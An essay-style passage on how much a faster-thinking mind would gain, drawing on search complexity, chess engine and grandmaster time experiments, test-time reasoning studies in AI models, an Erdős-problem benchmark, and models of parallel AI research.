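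*Understanding Time Complexity*, a UBC course page, reproduces figures from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. A computer 100 times faster can handle 6.64 more choices in the same time, and one 1,000 times faster can handle 9.97 more. According to OpenDSA's online textbook *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, a machine that handles 1,000 choices in an hour could handle 1,003 if it were ten times faster.

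Another reader of Aaronson's blog, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that a search sped up a thousandfold still finishes a thousand times sooner. He is also right, but whether this matters depends on how long the search was. At one test every microsecond, the course page gives 35.7 years for a search through all combinations of 50 choices. A machine 1,000 times faster needs 13 days, a large practical gain. With 60 choices, the time falls from 366 centuries to 37 years. With 100 choices, the faster machine still needs about 40 trillion years. Speed helps with searches just beyond a human's reach, but few blind searches fall in that range.

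### When the search is not blind

Aaronson called Pinker's argument a "switcheroo" because the example assumed an AI that was already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and was also faster. Einstein never tested theories at random, so calculations about blind search don't apply to him.

We can put this in numbers by supposing that good judgement rules out most of the wrong options before the thinker tries them. If *b* options remain open at each step on average, a search of *n* steps has *b*<sup>*n*</sup> branches, and a gain of *k* buys log *k* / log *b* more steps:

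| Options still open at each step | Extra steps at 10 times | Extra steps at 100 times | Extra steps at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 24 | 48 | 72 |

With an average of 1.1 options per step, the thinker usually sees only one sensible way forward, and the search doubles in size about every seven steps. The same speedup therefore gives this thinker about seven times as many extra steps as it gives one who faces two options each time. Pinker is right that scientific progress depends on the quality of the search. But thinkers with better judgement gain more from speed, so his point is a reason to expect Einstein to benefit more than a thinker with worse judgement.

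The search also becomes much easier if the thinker can check part of an answer before finishing it. If an answer consists of 30 yes-or-no choices and the thinker can test only complete answers, it may have to try about a billion combinations. If it can check each group of ten choices separately, it needs at most 3,072 tests (three times 1,024). If it can check each choice separately, it needs at most 60, and a thinker 100 times faster can settle 100 times as many choices in the same time.

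In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrates the value of finished units with two watchmakers whose customers keep telephoning. Each watch has about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in 100 for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon's shortcut counts only about five parts of work for each unit of ten. Even if Tempus worked 100 times faster, Hora would still finish a watch in a twentieth of the time.

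A mathematician can prove a lemma, a small result on the way to a larger one, and never have to return to it. A programmer can test one module before writing the next. Einstein could rely on special relativity while he worked on general relativity. It is much less clear what would count as a finished part of a unified theory of physics, or how anyone would know the part was right.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh takes an intermediate view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He warns that even exponential improvements in computing will not be enough to solve some problems. He concedes that computational complexity theory mostly describes worst cases, and that AI researchers often get round them with heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in practice. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects that even a superhuman mind will be unable to solve some kinds of problem. Extra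 speed would not overcome these limits, which human rivals would face too.

### Whether a great mind would run dry

In the discussion under Aaronson's post, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. There were quite a few such people, and some of them might have matched Einstein on an IQ test. Davis thought that this scientist, sped up 1,000 times, would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. He concluded that speed has little to do with genius, and that we can't be confident how much more a sped-up Einstein would have found after general relativity.

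The example is persuasive partly because "mediocre" can mean two things. One scientist might have breakthroughs so rarely that an ordinary career would probably end before he had one. Suppose he has a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough in each year of thought. His chance of at least one is 33 percent over a 40-year career and 63 percent over a century of thought, which takes one calendar year at 100 times speed. Over a thousand years of thought, he is almost certain to have one. Another scientist might start from a false assumption that he will never give up, and more years of thought would not help him.

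If we can't tell which kind of scientist we have and consider both equally likely, the chance of a breakthrough is 32 percent after a century of thought and never rises above 50 percent, however fast he thinks. The first few decades of additional thought are therefore worth the most. Each decade without a breakthrough also makes it more likely that the scientist's approach will never produce one.

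Einstein's career supplies some evidence. *Einstein-Years*, a post by a theoretical physicist who blogs as 4gravitons, points out that Einstein had several more decades to work after general relativity. He spent them on a unified theory and, as far as the physicist knows, made no useful progress. The physicist doubts that age explains this. Einstein had the right background, temperament and interests for the problems he solved, but his experience then led him towards a theory that was never going to work. The physicist suspects that even the greatest mind would run out of ideas if it had a thousand years.

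Einstein lived for 40 years after completing general relativity. At 100 times the speed, he would have gone through those years in about five months. If a fast thinker followed the same course, its owners would see brilliant work in the first few weeks and very little after that. They would at least find out quickly that its approach had failed, and a thinker with no reputation to defend might be more willing than a famous physicist to drop it. But Einstein is only one case, and other scientists have stayed productive by changing fields.

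The physicist concedes that Aaronson's broader point still stands. A century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone would not have produced in the same time. A simulated population of scientists that kept generating new geniuses would therefore avoid the problem, though it would require far more resources. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Einstein, because the physicists also had a century of experiments. It shows that many minds with new data went further than one mind, but not how much of the difference came from the minds.

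A post on the blog New Savanna explains Einstein's two periods with an analogy. Diamonds are unevenly scattered, and most lie in a rock called kimberlite. Robots that dig a thousand times faster than human miners will still find no diamonds in the middle of Vermont. On this view, Einstein began his career on kimberlite and later moved to barren ground. Thinking faster there would only have let him search more barren ground. The post adds that where someone starts is partly luck, since one of two equally skilled prospectors may start 100 miles from a deposit and the other 3,000.

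This second example is more favourable to speed than the first. A prospector who walks 100 times faster covers 3,000 miles in the time a rival needs for 30, so speed can make up for a bad start, though not for a prospector who keeps digging in Vermont. The fast thinker's results would depend heavily on whether it knew when to leave a problem. That takes judgement, which we have assumed stays at the human level.

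### The sped-up dog

Vinge's essay describes a more extreme case than Davis's scientist, a dog that thinks fast but gains no human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Walsh adapts this into the "Fast Thinking Dog" argument that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter similarly writes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and that the difference is not merely speed.

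Walsh uses the dog to argue against a runaway growth in intelligence, but in the same paper he predicted AI with superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. A faster thinker could probably get through years of reading and practice problems sooner. But a surgeon also learns from seeing patients recover from operations, and the patients would still heal at their usual speed.

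The dog is a poor model for a fast human because, even with a thousand years, it cannot write down what it learned in the first century and build on it in the second. A person can do this with notes, proofs and tested programs, which serve the same purpose as Simon's finished parts. This is presumably why human science has advanced so far in a few centuries without any comparable change in human brains.

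The dog example still shows that some abilities do not come from more time. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the conference version of his essay, adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone first "cleverly rewired" it and then ran it fast. But rewiring would improve the mind's quality, and the claim here is only about speed. Some ideas may be as far beyond human minds as chess is beyond dogs. If so, a fast human-level thinker would not find them, and we would have trouble even naming an example.

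### Answers that improve with time

Besides looking for new ideas, a fast thinker can use its time to improve the answer it already has. Hutter notes that many AI methods are "anytime algorithms", which have an answer ready whenever they stop and usually a better one if they run for longer. When there is a deadline, more speed therefore usually means a better answer. If a design is due in a week, a thinker that works 100 times as fast as a person can put nearly two years of human work into it.

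A faster mind could get better ideas simply by making many attempts and keeping the best. If the quality of its attempts varies at random, a single attempt beats, on average, half of all the attempts it might make, and the best of *N* attempts beats a share *N* / (*N* + 1). The best of ten therefore beats about 91 percent, and the best of 100 about 99 percent, so the second factor of ten adds much less than the first. The fast thinker could routinely achieve what a person achieves only on a very good day, even though no step of its thinking has improved.

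The method works only if the attempts really differ and the thinker can tell which is best. If all 100 attempts share the false assumption of Davis's scientist, so does the best one. James Cross, another of Aaronson's readers, asked what would stop an AI from discovering relativity without realising it and moving on. Aaronson replied by asking how Einstein knew. That is a fair answer for a copy of Einstein, which would have his judgement as well as his ideas, but it is less reassuring for a thinker that can produce a great idea by chance and is only an average judge of ideas.

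How much an answer can improve also depends on the problem. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a perfect strategy is easy to learn and further thinking is useless. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would require searching to the end of every possible game, so in practice there is always room to play better. Search and planning problems are often like chess in this way. Hutter notes that in realistic problems that require learning, many algorithms level off before they reach the best possible answer, however much computing they get. Experiments on chess players and AI models give a better idea of how quickly the benefit of extra thinking shrinks.

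### Which versions of the claim survive

The safest claim is that a faster mind would reach the same results sooner. Even Davis accepted that a fast Einstein might have produced the papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, if we ignore his dealings with people who were not sped up. Davis was unimpressed, and compared this to playing a videotape of human history at 1,000 times speed. But on such a tape everyone speeds up together. A single fast thinker among ordinary people would reach results long before they did, so they could start using those results earlier.

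The benefit could be large for discoveries delayed mainly because no one has thought of them. Araújo argued that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published it. He thought a fast mind could also have developed the mathematics for general relativity without new experiments, and reached it 53 years early. His argument relies on hindsight, because it assumes that a thinker in 1862 would have seen a reason to question ordinary ideas of space and time. Still, a thinker with a century to think would have time to question many ideas that turned out to be sound.

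A second version is that the faster mind produces more results. This is plausible where many open problems suit the thinker's training, as in a large program with thousands of known faults, but doubtful for great discoveries by one mind. Davis similarly argued that a fast Jane Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but that a novel draws on a lifetime of experience, and running her again would not necessarily have produced *Emma*. Aaronson asked what Davis would say if a jury of scholars who had never read Austen judged a thousand new novels by the simulated author to be as good as the originals. This would be a good test, but the question gives no reason to expect the simulation to pass it.

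Aaronson finally offered a weaker claim that he hoped Davis and Pinker would accept. He said civilisation seemed about to begin an uncontrolled experiment, in which intellectual problem-solving increases enormously while almost everything else stays the same. The new minds might change the world by thinking alone, or they might achieve nothing useful because they lack material from the physical world. On this view, we would learn how many extra results they produce by measuring.

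The last version, that a faster mind would reach results no human would, depends on why no human would reach them. Suppose a proof requires 300 years of connected work by one able mathematician, in parts that can each be checked. No single person could finish it, but a thinker with a gain of 100 could do so in three years if its mind stayed flexible for three subjective centuries, which is longer than Hanson expects an emulation to remain competitive. That would be a superhuman achievement in a reasonable sense, although a human mathematician could follow each step. But if no human would reach a result because it requires a kind of insight that people lack, speed gives us no reason to expect it.

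## What longer thinking buys in chess, mathematics and AI models

For results that people can reach, we can measure the value of extra thinking by giving the same mind more time on the same kind of task. Chess suits this well because players of known ability compete at many speeds and a single rating scale covers all the results.

### The value of a doubling in computer chess

Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. According to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a draw counts as half a point, a player who leads by *D* points can expect to score

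expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

Suppose that doubling a chess program's thinking time raises its Elo rating by 70 points. Ten times the time is 3.3 doublings, or about 230 points, so the program would score 79 percent against the same program with the original time. A hundred times the time is 6.6 doublings, or about 465 points, and it would score 94 percent.

The Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives measured figures to replace the 70. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller ran eight matches of 3,000 games between the program Komodo 9.3 and a copy that had half the time. Both also received a little extra time for each move.

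| Seconds per game | Gain in points | Won by the slower-paced copy | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

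The rating gain from doubling the thinking time fell by almost two-thirds between the fastest match and the slowest. Some of this decline comes from the way ratings treat draws, as Adam Hair pointed out in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Two very strong players draw most of their games, which pulls the score towards 50 percent. The copy with more time won 7.7 games for each loss in the fastest match and 4.3 in the slowest. If we ignore draws, the rating gain fell by only 28 percent.

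Strangmüller's slowest games lasted less than an hour and a half, so any estimate for slower chess is an extrapolation. Kai Laskos, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, suggested as a rule of thumb that doubling the time per move adds 107 × *t*<sup>−0.2</sup> Elo points, where *t* is the number of seconds per move. Each doubling would therefore add about 87 percent as many points as the one before. At three minutes a move, a normal pace in human tournaments, the next doubling would add about 38 points.

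We can add up successive doublings to estimate the gain from 10 or 100 times the thinking:

| Basis of the estimate | 10 times the time | 100 times the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 points for every doubling | 233 points, 79% | 465 points, 94% |
| Komodo, starting from 10 seconds a game | 421 points, 92% | 694 points, 98% |
| Komodo, ending at 2,560 seconds a game | 213 points, 77% | 575 points, 96% |
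| Laskos's rule, starting from 3 minutes a move | 108 points, 65% | 176 points, 73% |

A direct match could give a different result, because rating gains don't always add up exactly when many games are drawn. But the gain clearly depends heavily on how much time the program already has. By Laskos's rule, even unlimited time would add only about 290 points to a program that already had three minutes a move.

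The gain also depends on the program and the positions it plays. Blass claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling, compared with about 70 points in the past. *Useful data*, from the project behind Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, reports gains between these figures. With eight times as long to think as the newer Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 gained 61 points per doubling in ten-second games from lopsided positions and 21 in one-minute games from more balanced ones.

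In the same tests, a better program made up for less thinking time, especially in slower games. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well when Stockfish 17 had ten seconds a game, and about 16 times as long when Stockfish 17 had a minute.

### Grandmasters with more time

Chess programs examine far more positions than people do, so their results may not apply to a human-level mind. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) discusses more relevant evidence from Chabris and Hearst, who studied games between grandmasters at different speeds. The players had about three minutes a move in slow games and less than 30 seconds in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst used a computer to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves worse than the computer's choice by at least the value of one and a half pawns.

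The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones, so they made 27 percent fewer when they had about six times as long to think. When they played at the rapid pace without seeing the board, they made 7.63.

If every further sixfold increase in thinking time removed the same share of blunders, a grandmaster with ten times the usual time would make about 3.4 blunders per 1,000 moves, and one with 100 times would make about 2.3. But 100 times three minutes is five hours per move, and these games provide no evidence about play at that pace.

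Chabris and Hearst considered the difference between slow and rapid games substantial, but Gobet thought it surprisingly small for such a large cut in thinking time. He argued that grandmasters mostly recognise good moves from familiar patterns, so they depend less on looking ahead. He also warned that counting blunders misses small errors, which may decide more games between grandmasters. A few players, he added, may have made most of the blunders.

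Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, had reached a similar view from the results of Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player. When he played several strong opponents at once, he had much less time per move but performed only slightly below his usual standard. Whether the drop was slight is debatable, because losing 100 rating points would have taken him to around tenth in the world.

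Gobet also recalls a comparison by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, which is more than the speed advantage we are considering.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) found that players' results in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in their ratings, although they had less than 5 percent of the normal time. This shows that largely the same people are good at fast and slow chess, but it doesn't measure how much worse they play when they hurry. If everyone became 300 points weaker in blitz, their results would predict their ratings just as well.

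*Fair time handicaps*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives a rough estimate of the loss from having less time. Players in the site's tournaments can choose to halve their own time before a game, and the post uses tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did so. Halving the time lowered that player's performance by 155 rating points in five-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 293 in one-minute games. Some of the loss in the one-minute games probably comes from having too little time to move the pieces. Players may also have chosen the handicap against opponents they found easy to beat.

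So doubling the thinking time helped these amateurs more than it helped Komodo, even in Komodo's fastest match. The grandmasters' results suggest that doubling helps less when people already have several minutes a move, but we cannot convert a blunder rate into rating points without knowing how often blunders decide games.

### AI models that reason for longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes three ways to use more computing on an answer without changing the model. The model can extend one line of reasoning, produce many complete answers, or search among partly finished ones. The first most resembles a single mind thinking for longer, and researchers measure the length of the reasoning in tokens.

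A model may gain far more from starting to reason than from reasoning for longer. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10. Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 8,192 then added 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families.

At a middle setting, the models averaged only 590 to 1,611 tokens per question, or 7 to 20 percent of the limit. Raising the limit makes no difference to a model that stops that early, so we can't conclude from this result that eight times as much thinking is nearly useless.

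Easy questions leave little room for longer thinking to help. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested several token limits on GSM8K and MATH-500, two standard sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy at the lowest limit, 256 tokens, was already about as high as with no limit. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, accuracy never stabilized, because some attempts reached an answer while others continued without one.

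*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion weights each on 60 AIME problems, raising the token limit from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. At 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2 and 24.8 percent of the problems. Their accuracy rose until about 12,000 tokens and then began to fall. At the pace of human speech, 12,000 tokens take about an hour, so the experiment provides evidence about minutes and hours of thought, but not years.

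On some tasks, accuracy starts to fall much sooner. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant material in the middle. A question might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 percent as it reasoned for longer. Its reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

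Without instructions on how long to reason, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions was 70 percent for its shortest answers and 30 percent for its longest. That comparison may exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, because a model may write more on questions it would get wrong anyway. R1 did not show this decline when Gema and colleagues set the length through instructions. Similarly, on a set of logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini became more accurate when they told it to reason for longer, although its longer answers were less accurate without such instructions.

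The type of distraction mattered too. When the irrelevant material was computer code, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 worse and OpenAI's o3 better. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, and they found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may ignore these distractions.

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Cutting off the reasoning at 300 tokens lowered scores on tasks that needed reasoning. On tasks that mainly required seeing what was in the picture, longer answers generally didn't help and sometimes led the model to describe things that weren't there.

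Training can also change whether longer reasoning helps or hurts on the same task, even for the same kind of model. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded sound reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent. A version that also learned to avoid needless reasoning reached 77.1 percent with only 35 to 40 tokens.

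### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test much closer to research than school competitions or counting questions. It uses 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

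Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems. An attempt ended when the model found a proof or disproof, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved five problems at least once across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The original test had cost about $20,000.

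| Problem number | Successful attempts | Hours for each solution | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8, 9, 16 and 17 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 | $617 |

Astra's fastest solutions to the five problems took 5, 8, 20, 27 and 41 hours. A time limit of 5 hours would have been enough for one problem, 10 hours for two, 20 for three, 40 for four and 80 for all five, so each doubling added one problem. But five problems are far too few to establish a rule, and the pattern depends on picking the fastest of several attempts. Many attempts also ran out of money well before 80 hours, and some might have succeeded later.

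Money was the tighter limit in the original test too. Astra's runs on the two problems it solved cost about $15 an hour, so $300 would have lasted about 20 of the 72 hours allowed. A version that ran ten times faster at the same price per token would have used up the $300 in two hours and probably solved the same two problems.

The budget also differed somewhat from what Epoch AI intended. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software calculated its costs using an older model's prices. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, and the tool that showed its remaining budget was wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores by counting only solutions with a true cost of $300 or less, but they could not correct how Astra had paced its work.

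The larger total of $220,000 is even harder to interpret as thinking time. It paid for many separate attempts, including repeated solutions of problems that Astra had already solved. Each new attempt starts from the beginning, whereas a mind that thinks for longer continues from what it already knows. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, about three per problem, and solved none of them. Astra may still be able to solve some of these, because a problem that it could solve one time in three would remain unsolved after three attempts 30 percent of the time.

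A good mathematical idea may also take a lot of work to express in Lean. When an earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof used. An attempt that ran out of money may have found the right idea but failed to finish writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic test that varies the budget per attempt and the number of attempts.

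By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Some of the problems that Astra could not solve in September were therefore solvable, but we can't tell how much of the progress came from longer thinking and how much from better models.

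### Three shapes of return

A thinker with a thinking gain of 100 can do 100 tasks in the time a person needs for one, or think about one task for 100 times as long. Doing more tasks raises its output in proportion to the gain, provided that enough similar tasks are waiting. The return from thinking longer about one task may not grow in proportion.

Suppose that a person with a normal amount of thinking time would solve ten problems from a large collection. The table shows what a thinker of equal ability would achieve if its output grew in three different ways:

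| Shape | Rule in this example | At 10 times the thinking | At 100 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Output is 10 × *k* | 100 problems | 1,000 problems |
| Logarithmic | Each doubling adds one problem | 13.3 problems | 16.6 problems |
| Levelling off | Output is 12 − 2/*k*, so it never exceeds 12 | 11.8 problems | 11.98 problems |

Going from 10 to 100 times as much thinking solves 900 more problems if returns are proportional, 3.3 more if they are logarithmic, and about 0.2 more if they level off. If Pinker's argument from exponential search is right, returns will be logarithmic. They are more likely to be proportional for routine work that divides into separate pieces, and they must eventually level off for a task with a best possible answer.

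Real returns can also fall between these shapes. *Think Fast* (2026) compared frontier AI models by the longest tasks they could do without writing out their reasoning. It measured task length both by the time people need and by the number of tokens a reasoning model needs. A tenfold increase in tokens went with a sevenfold increase in human time, which is close to proportional. However, this comparison is between different models, so it does not show what one model would achieve with ten times as long to think.

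The shape of the returns can also depend on the unit of measurement. If each doubling of time adds 70 rating points in chess, the return is logarithmic in points. But each doubling also multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5, so a player who starts at even odds reaches 3.8 to 1 with ten times the time and 14.5 to 1 with 100 times. Both descriptions are correct, so we have to choose the unit that matches what we want, which might be the number of correct proofs or the chance of having one proof by a deadline.

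To find out which shape applies, we need to test the same thinker on the same tasks with at least three amounts of thinking, such as 1, 10 and 100 hours, because any of the three shapes can fit the results from only two. If the second tenfold increase multiplies the results as much as the first, the return is proportional or close to it. If it adds the same amount as the first, the return is logarithmic, and if it adds much less, the return is levelling off.

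The test has to record how much thinking the thinker actually did, because it may stop before reaching the limit. The tasks also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Otherwise a score may level off because it is close to 100 percent, much as chess ratings bunch together when most games are draws.

A thinker whose results get worse with more thinking could in principle stop sooner and keep its earlier answer. But it has to recognise when to stop, and Claude Opus 4 often failed to do so on questions about two pieces of fruit. A person of professional ability would rarely make that mistake, though people can also talk themselves out of a correct answer.

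Applying the curve from one of these tasks to another would be a mistake. In chess, the value of doubling the thinking time changes with the pace of the game, and longer reasoning can help an AI model on one question and hurt it on the next. The Erdős test measures how well a model solves problems that somebody has already stated. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. Having a hundred times as long to think might help far more with one of these than with the other, and we would have to test them separately to know.

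## One fast thinker, many thinkers, and a research team fifty times faster

Adding thinkers is another way to get more thinking done on a problem. Fifty researchers working for a year and one researcher working for a year at 50 times human speed both do 50 years of thinking, but they are unlikely to achieve the same amount. Forecasts of rapid progress in AI often assume that researchers will be both faster and more numerous.

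### Fifty people and one person at fifty times the speed

In Katja Grace's example, a person working at ten times the speed finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately save much less. *Superintelligence 5* notes that how much they save depends on how widely their times vary. If each person needs between 8 and 12 minutes, the first of ten to finish takes about 8.4 minutes on average, instead of the 10 that one person would take. But if finding the fact is pure luck, with the same chance of success every minute, the first of ten finishes in a tenth of the usual time, as quickly as the fast searcher.

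Some research can be divided among many people, and some has to be done in sequence. If a proof needs 50 lemmas and none depends on another, 50 mathematicians can each prove one at the same time. If each lemma builds on the one before, 49 of the mathematicians have to wait, but one mathematician working at 50 times the speed still finishes in a fiftieth of the time it would take at normal speed.

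People in a group also have to keep each other informed. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs, and nobody can use a colleague's result until they hear about it. Grace observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, but the company may take months or years to work out what its assistants should do.

Groups duplicate work too. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have discovered only one algorithm (Trammell, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A commenter on a separate post about AI research worried that 1,000 research groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times over.

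Grace concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, except perhaps when the group benefits from its members' different knowledge and approaches. A fast mind could try different approaches at different times, but it may not think of them. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Copies of an AI model currently lack this variety because they share biases, although he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. A single fast thinker has no colleagues to correct its biases.

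### What each extra researcher adds

Economists often describe the losses from working in parallel with a single exponent, λ:

output ∝ *N*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *N* is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the staff.

| Increase in staff | Output at λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.4 | At λ = 0.7 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
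| 5 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 5 times |
| 50 times | 3.2 times | 4.8 times | 15 times | 50 times |
| 100 times | 4.0 times | 6.3 times | 25 times | 100 times |

The exponent λ probably falls as a team grows. If we assume λ is 0.7 for a fivefold increase and 0.3 for a fiftyfold one, both increases multiply output by about 3. Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that fully automating AI research could expand its workforce 100-fold even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. That workforce would produce 4 times as much if λ is 0.3, or 25 times as much if λ is 0.7. Chan and colleagues think such growth could overcome diminishing returns, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

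Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can hold for very large teams. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes. No number of extra engineers could do this, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Better tools can increase how much a large team can achieve. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, after which progress might depend on how quickly the tools for dividing up work improve.

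In the discussion under Grace's guide, Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, in which case total output hardly changed. This could imply an even lower λ, but it could also mean that problems get harder over time, in which case extra scientists could still be very useful. A physicist who had studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the early experiments on it were simple and that each new one had to be harder because someone had already done the easy ones.

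Trammell proposes separating the two effects by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. The problem would be equally hard for every group, so the results would show when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Three companies with the same computing

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary AI companies to estimate how much a fast team could achieve. The companies differ in their staff and in how long that staff has to work, but each has the same total computing, 10 million H100-years. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

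| | Slow company | Normal company | Fast company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time they have to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality | All at today's median for a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading AI companies | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

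The fast company represents one whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. It would have 10 million chips for one calendar year, but its researchers would experience that year as 50 years, as if they had 200,000 chips for all that time.

The question is how much each company would improve its algorithms, meaning how much it would reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little, since 800 people can hardly plan a research programme in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would match the slow company's total progress in at most a tenth of its year.

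They then reverse the comparison. Moving from the normal company to the fast one again multiplies the working time by 50 and improves the staff. The number of people grows 50-fold instead of fivefold, but with the λ values above, each increase is worth a factor of about 3. So anyone who thinks the slow company would do far worse than the normal one should expect the fast company to speed up progress at least tenfold. If the fast company would gain little because computing power limits progress, then the slow company should do nearly as well as the normal one. Greenblatt's best guess is that the fast company would progress about 20 times as fast as the normal one.

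Only part of this gain comes from speed. The factor of 50 is a thinking gain that includes the factor of 3 for working day and night. That leaves a factor of about 17, which is an upper limit on the speed factor *s* because it also includes gains from coordinating better and sharing work with weaker models.

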